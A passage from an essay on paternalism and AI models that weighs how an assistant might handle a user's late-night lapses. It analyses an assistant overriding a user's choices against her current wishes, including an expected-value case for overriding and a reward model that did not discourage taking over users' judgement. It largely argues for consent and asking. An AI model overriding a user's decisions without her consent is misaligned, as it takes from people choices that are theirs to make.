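Sugden thinks even this concedes too little. Thomas may agree to the operation, then read a website that stresses its risks just before surgery and wish he had refused. His judgement still depends on how the options were last described to him, so it isn't reliable even after the nudge has worked. Maya's judgements at midnight and at breakfast have the same problem. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* also starts from the finding that people construct their preferences when they face a choice, and looks for a standard of bad choice that doesn't depend on hidden, consistent preferences.

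Unlike a cafeteria manager, who has to choose a single display for everyone, an assistant can ask Maya which of her judgements she wants it to follow. Her answer will also depend on when it asks, so it doesn't prove that her 9 pm judgement is the truer one. But her answer gives the assistant permission to follow that judgement, which it couldn't get by studying her more closely.

### From saying nothing to refusing

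At midnight, Maya's assistant could do any of the following:

| What the assistant does | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Says nothing | No permission, though the app may still start the next video |
| Asks whether she wants to carry on | A fair chance that she would like to stop |
| Reminds her that she planned to stop at 11 | A plan that she told it about and hasn't dropped |
| Adds a ten-minute delay that she requested | Her request, as long as it is still in force |
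| Moves duller videos to the top unasked | Consent to being steered, which she hasn't given |
| Refuses to play any more | A clear instruction from her, with a way to withdraw it |

The table lists the actions roughly in order of how much permission they need, starting with the least. Ranking them by how much they get in Maya's way would give a different order, because the delay stops her for ten minutes while reordering doesn't stop her at all. Thaler and Sunstein might therefore consider reordering gentler. But Maya knows about the delay and can object to it, whereas she may never notice that the app has moved the videos she likes further down. The app's developers have to show the videos in some order, but they can tell her what that order is for and let her change it.

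Reminding a user of her plan is less intrusive than it may seem, since the assistant only repeats what she said. "You planned to stop at 11" does this, but "You'll hate yourself again tomorrow" uses her guilt to push her. Even a neutral reminder becomes a kind of pressure if she made the plan two years ago and no longer believes in it.

Sunstein would call some of these steps paternalistic even if Maya had asked for them. He describes a satellite navigation device as paternalistic about means, because it is supposed to be better than drivers at finding the way to a place they have chosen. Sugden replies that hiring a gardener or a mechanic would then be paternalistic too, and the word would lose any useful meaning. If paternalism means steering people without their consent, a delay that Maya requested isn't paternalistic, whoever built it.

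Her consent covers only what she agreed to. If she asks for a delay on videos, the assistant is not permitted to hide late messages from her sister as well. She also cannot consent for other people. Daniel can ask an assistant to block out his Saturdays for work, but if it also silences his daughter's messages, it affects someone who never agreed. Even if Huck had sincerely asked for help turning Jim in, his resolution to do it would have been no reason to help him.

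### When it is worth asking

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.67 chance that Maya doesn't endorse staying up tonight, the estimate reached earlier from a single remark at breakfast. If it stops the videos and is right, she is better off by 4, as in the model where the videos bring a pleasure of 6 and a cost of 10. If it is wrong, it takes away an evening she wanted and damages her trust. Say that this loss is 10. The expected result of overriding her is then

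0.67 × 4 − 0.33 × 10 ≈ 2.7 − 3.3 = −0.6

If the assistant asks her instead, the interruption subtracts 0.5 from the result. Suppose she answers truthfully and goes to bed only on the nights when she thinks she should. The expected result is then 0.67 × 4 − 0.5, or about 2.2.

These figures depend on how likely it is that she doesn't endorse the late night, and on whether she acts on her answer. An akratic person might reply "Yes, I should stop" and start another video. The last row of this table assumes that she stops on only 40% of the nights when she thinks she should:

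| | Probability 0.40 | Probability 0.67 | Probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding her | −4.4 | −0.6 | +3.3 |
| Asking, if she always acts on her answer | +1.1 | +2.2 | +3.3 |
| Asking, if she often ignores her answer | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.0 |

The 0.40 column may be the most realistic, because 0.40 was the assistant's estimate before Maya voiced any regret. To use 0.67 at midnight, the assistant has to assume that tonight is like the night she regretted.

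If she always acts on her answers, the probability must be above 0.95 for overriding her to be better than asking. If she often ignores them, the threshold falls to about 0.77. The argument for overriding people is therefore strongest for those with the weakest wills, because asking helps them least. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that asking will make paternalism unnecessary.

The result also depends on how bad it is to override Maya wrongly. If that counted as a loss of 4 rather than 10, then at a probability of 0.67 overriding her would have an expected value of about +1.4. Asking her would still be better if she acts on her answer, but worse if she often ignores it. This calculation assumes that a large enough benefit could outweigh the harm of overriding her. Someone who thinks she has a right to decide her own bedtime would reject overriding her even at a probability of 0.99.

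Asking every night would also burden her more than the table suggests. People get tired of a repeated question and may start to dismiss it without thinking, which would make their answers less truthful. At a probability of 0.40, the benefit disappears once the burden of each question reaches 1.6, even if she always acts on her answer. The assistant could ask only on nights she is likely to regret, but the program built to predict regretted phone sessions did little better than guessing for people it had no data on. It would probably do better to ask her once a week whether she still wants to stop at 11, and what it should do when she doesn't stop.

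### Instructions given in advance

In a *Ulysses contract*, a person asks others to hold them to a decision even if they later object. The name comes from Homer's Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens even though their song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be released. Such a contract would help Maya when asking her questions doesn't, and the assistant would be following her instruction.

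Psychiatry has a version of this called a *psychiatric advance directive*, in which people write down while they are well which treatments they would accept or refuse in a future crisis. Some also ask doctors to treat them even if they object at the time. Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed people with bipolar disorder in Britain, and most respondents favoured these self-binding directives, usually because they knew that illness distorted their thinking.

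But these directives normally take effect only when someone else, usually a doctor, finds that the patient has lost the capacity to decide. Maya still has that capacity at midnight. She is tired and tempted, but she understands what she is choosing and could explain why. Even if she is acting from weakness of will, she is choosing freely. Her 9 pm instruction therefore has less authority over her at midnight than a directive has over a patient in a manic episode.

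Her request for the lock still has some authority, because she made it knowing that a lock would be useless if it opened as soon as she asked. A reasonable compromise is to let her cancel at any time but make her wait. Cancelling for tonight could take ten minutes, and changing the rule could take until morning. She should also be able to list exceptions beforehand, such as a late call from her sister.

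The assistant then needs some way to tell whether she is giving in or has changed her mind. It can't be certain, but several things would help:

- **Whether anything has changed.** If her manager has cancelled the morning meeting, she has a new reason to stay up. A hard day isn't a new reason if she said at 9 pm that she would use it as an excuse.
- **What she wants to change.** If she has decided that 11 pm is too early, she should be willing to change the rule for tomorrow as well. Wanting only tonight off is more typical of a lapse, although a series finale may be a sensible exception.
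- **Whether the new view lasts.** If she still wants to stay up after the delay, and stands by it the following evening, she is more likely to have changed her mind.

Each of these signs can mislead. Emily, the chemistry student, left her degree on impulse and never regretted it. An assistant that applied these tests on the day she left would have seen her abruptly drop a long-held plan without any new information. Holding her to the plan might have kept her in the wrong career for years, while wrongly holding Maya to hers spoils one evening. So the longer an instruction would bind someone, the more readily the assistant should release them. It could also let every instruction expire after a month unless the person renews it. Maya would then have some experience of the lock when she decided whether to keep it, and she wouldn't stay bound by an old resolution just because she forgot to cancel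 it.

### What developers tell their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for how their assistants should treat people's long-term interests. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to weigh a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. They contrast this with apps that serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds real value to their lives and not out of compulsion.

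They judge dependence by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it. But if they have said they want to improve their programming, Claude has a reason to teach them. Their stated goal changes what counts as help, as Maya's resolution would.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone chooses a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs. Claude may influence people by sharing evidence, giving sound arguments, or appealing to their emotions in ways that are accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. By this standard, if Maya felt awful after her last late night, Claude could remind her of that, but it couldn't exaggerate her guilt to get her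 to bed.

In one of their examples, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done. It can point out that hindsight makes things clear that weren't clear at the time, and that the person's grief shows how much they cared. This answer separates a bad outcome from a bad choice, and it treats the person's guilt as evidence of love but not as proof of fault.

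OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, contains some rules that nobody can override and some defaults that users or developers can change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties" in October 2025. It discourages language that could make people more isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. Users can't switch it off, so it applies even to someone who says they are happy to rely on the assistant for company. The section therefore leaves less to the individual than Anthropic's test of what people would endorse on reflection. It protects people whose wishes the assistant has already shaped, but it may frustrate someone who has chosen that reliance after careful thought.

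In September 2025, OpenAI added a rule that assistants that take actions may act only within a scope the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly. They should also prefer reversible actions. A delay that Maya requested easily fits this rule. Burying her favourite videos may or may not fit, depending on how broadly someone interprets "implicitly". OpenAI has also added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, who it says benefit from clearer boundaries.

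These documents describe the companies' aims. Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a target. The gap between aims and behaviour can be large in this area. The Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not discourage answers that took over a user's judgement.

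### A system built around recurring regrets

Researchers have also tried building a system around people's own regrets. In *Breaking Negative Cycles*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to list regrets or unmet wishes that came up several times a week, such as arguments that kept going the same way. They chose 20 people whose regrets mattered to them and were at least partly under their control. For 15 days, participants used a phone app to record short voice entries whenever something relevant happened.

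Every five days, participants read transcripts of their entries, wrote down what they could have done differently, and then made "if-then" plans, which link an obstacle to a response. Maya's might be "If I want another video at 11, I'll put my phone in the kitchen." Half of the participants answered open questions. The other half got prompts based on a theory of how people regulate their emotions. These prompts asked about avoiding a situation, changing it, shifting attention, seeing it differently and controlling their reaction.

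Over the 15 days, participants improved on a questionnaire about *coping flexibility*, the ability to notice that a way of coping isn't working, drop it and try another. Their scores for difficulty in managing emotions didn't change reliably. People given guided prompts carried out about 1.2 more plans in each five-day period than people given open questions. But they also wrote about twice as many plans, an average of 6.5 compared with 3.3, so this doesn't show that they were better at following through.

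The trial can't show that the system caused the improvement, because everyone used it. Participants also met a researcher online every five days and received $60 to $80. People may also get better at handling a problem just because they have agreed to work on it. Fifteen days is too short to show whether any change lasted.

The design is still a good example of using regret without taking over people's decisions. Participants named the regrets, proposed the alternatives and wrote the plans themselves, without AI. Many found it hard to keep thinking of new alternatives. Kim and colleagues plan to test whether AI could help with this, but they recognise that it might undermine people's sense of directing their own change. If an AI proposes most of the plans, people may follow an idea of a better life that came from the AI while believing it is their own.

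The open questions asked what people could have done differently and what within them held them back from their wish, so Daniel could have used them to plan for more work on Saturdays without considering whether to drop his vow. An assistant could avoid this by asking, before any planning, "Do you still think you should?" One participant who used the guided prompts said they "forced me to stop blaming myself", so reflection can sometimes ease self-criticism as well as turn it into a plan.

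### What a record of guilt is worth to a seller

An assistant that asked Maya about her regrets for a year would know which temptations she gives in to, at what time and in what mood. It could use this record to help her, but a company could use it to show her a new series on the nights when she is least able to resist, then advertise sleeping tablets to her the next morning. A toy shop that knew about Daniel's guilt over his daughter would know when to contact him. A gambling company could identify people who find gambling hard to resist by checking who has locked themselves out of their accounts, then send each of them an offer on the day the lock ends, when it would be most effective.

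The companies that hold such records may also earn money from lapses. Sugden cites a news report in which the betting firm complained that the lock-out button was hurting its profits. A video app that makes money from viewing time has a similar conflict of interest, even if its developers want to help Maya stop.

People hold back when they think somebody might be listening. Some participants in the study by Kim and colleagues found it hard to be honest because the system stored their recordings, and 60% had trouble finding a private place to talk. Poor privacy therefore makes the evidence worse as well as exposing people to harm. People will tend to withhold their most shameful regrets, so an assistant that learns from the rest may conclude that its user worries mostly about minor things, such as bedtimes and snacks.

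Designers have often neglected this. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) examined 134 interactive systems from three decades of research, including tools for tracking moods, habits and phone use. In 56 cases, the designers didn't discuss in their papers how they treated the inner states they collected. In 51, the system rather than the person set the pace of use. Akhtar chose well-known examples, so the figures don't show how common these faults are in products that people buy.

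European law restricts how AI systems infer people's emotions, but it mostly doesn't cover inferences from what they write. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it permits emotion recognition, but classes it as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to tell the people exposed to it. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces, voices and typing rhythm. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission limits the ban to biometric data too, and says that analysing the wording of a text falls outside it.

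A program that detects guilt in Maya's voice journal counts as an emotion recognition system if it analyses her tone, but not if it analyses only the transcript. Daniel's employer is banned from analysing his voice for signs of guilt about unfinished work, but the ban doesn't cover searching his emails for them. A separate ban on manipulative AI does apply to text, but only to techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An advert for sleeping tablets would probably be allowed under that ban.

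The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, covers Maya's written regrets as personal data. It gives her the right to see what a company holds about her and to stop the company from using it for direct marketing. It also protects information about health and religion more strictly, which would include many of the things people feel guiltiest about. These rights help most if she knows the record exists and what the company has inferred from it.

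Developers can reduce the danger by storing less of what users say. To learn whether Maya endorses her late nights, an assistant needs only the date, when she meant to stop, when she did, and whether she stands by having stayed up. It can store these on her phone, where the company's advertising systems can't access them, and delete the rest of what she said at breakfast.
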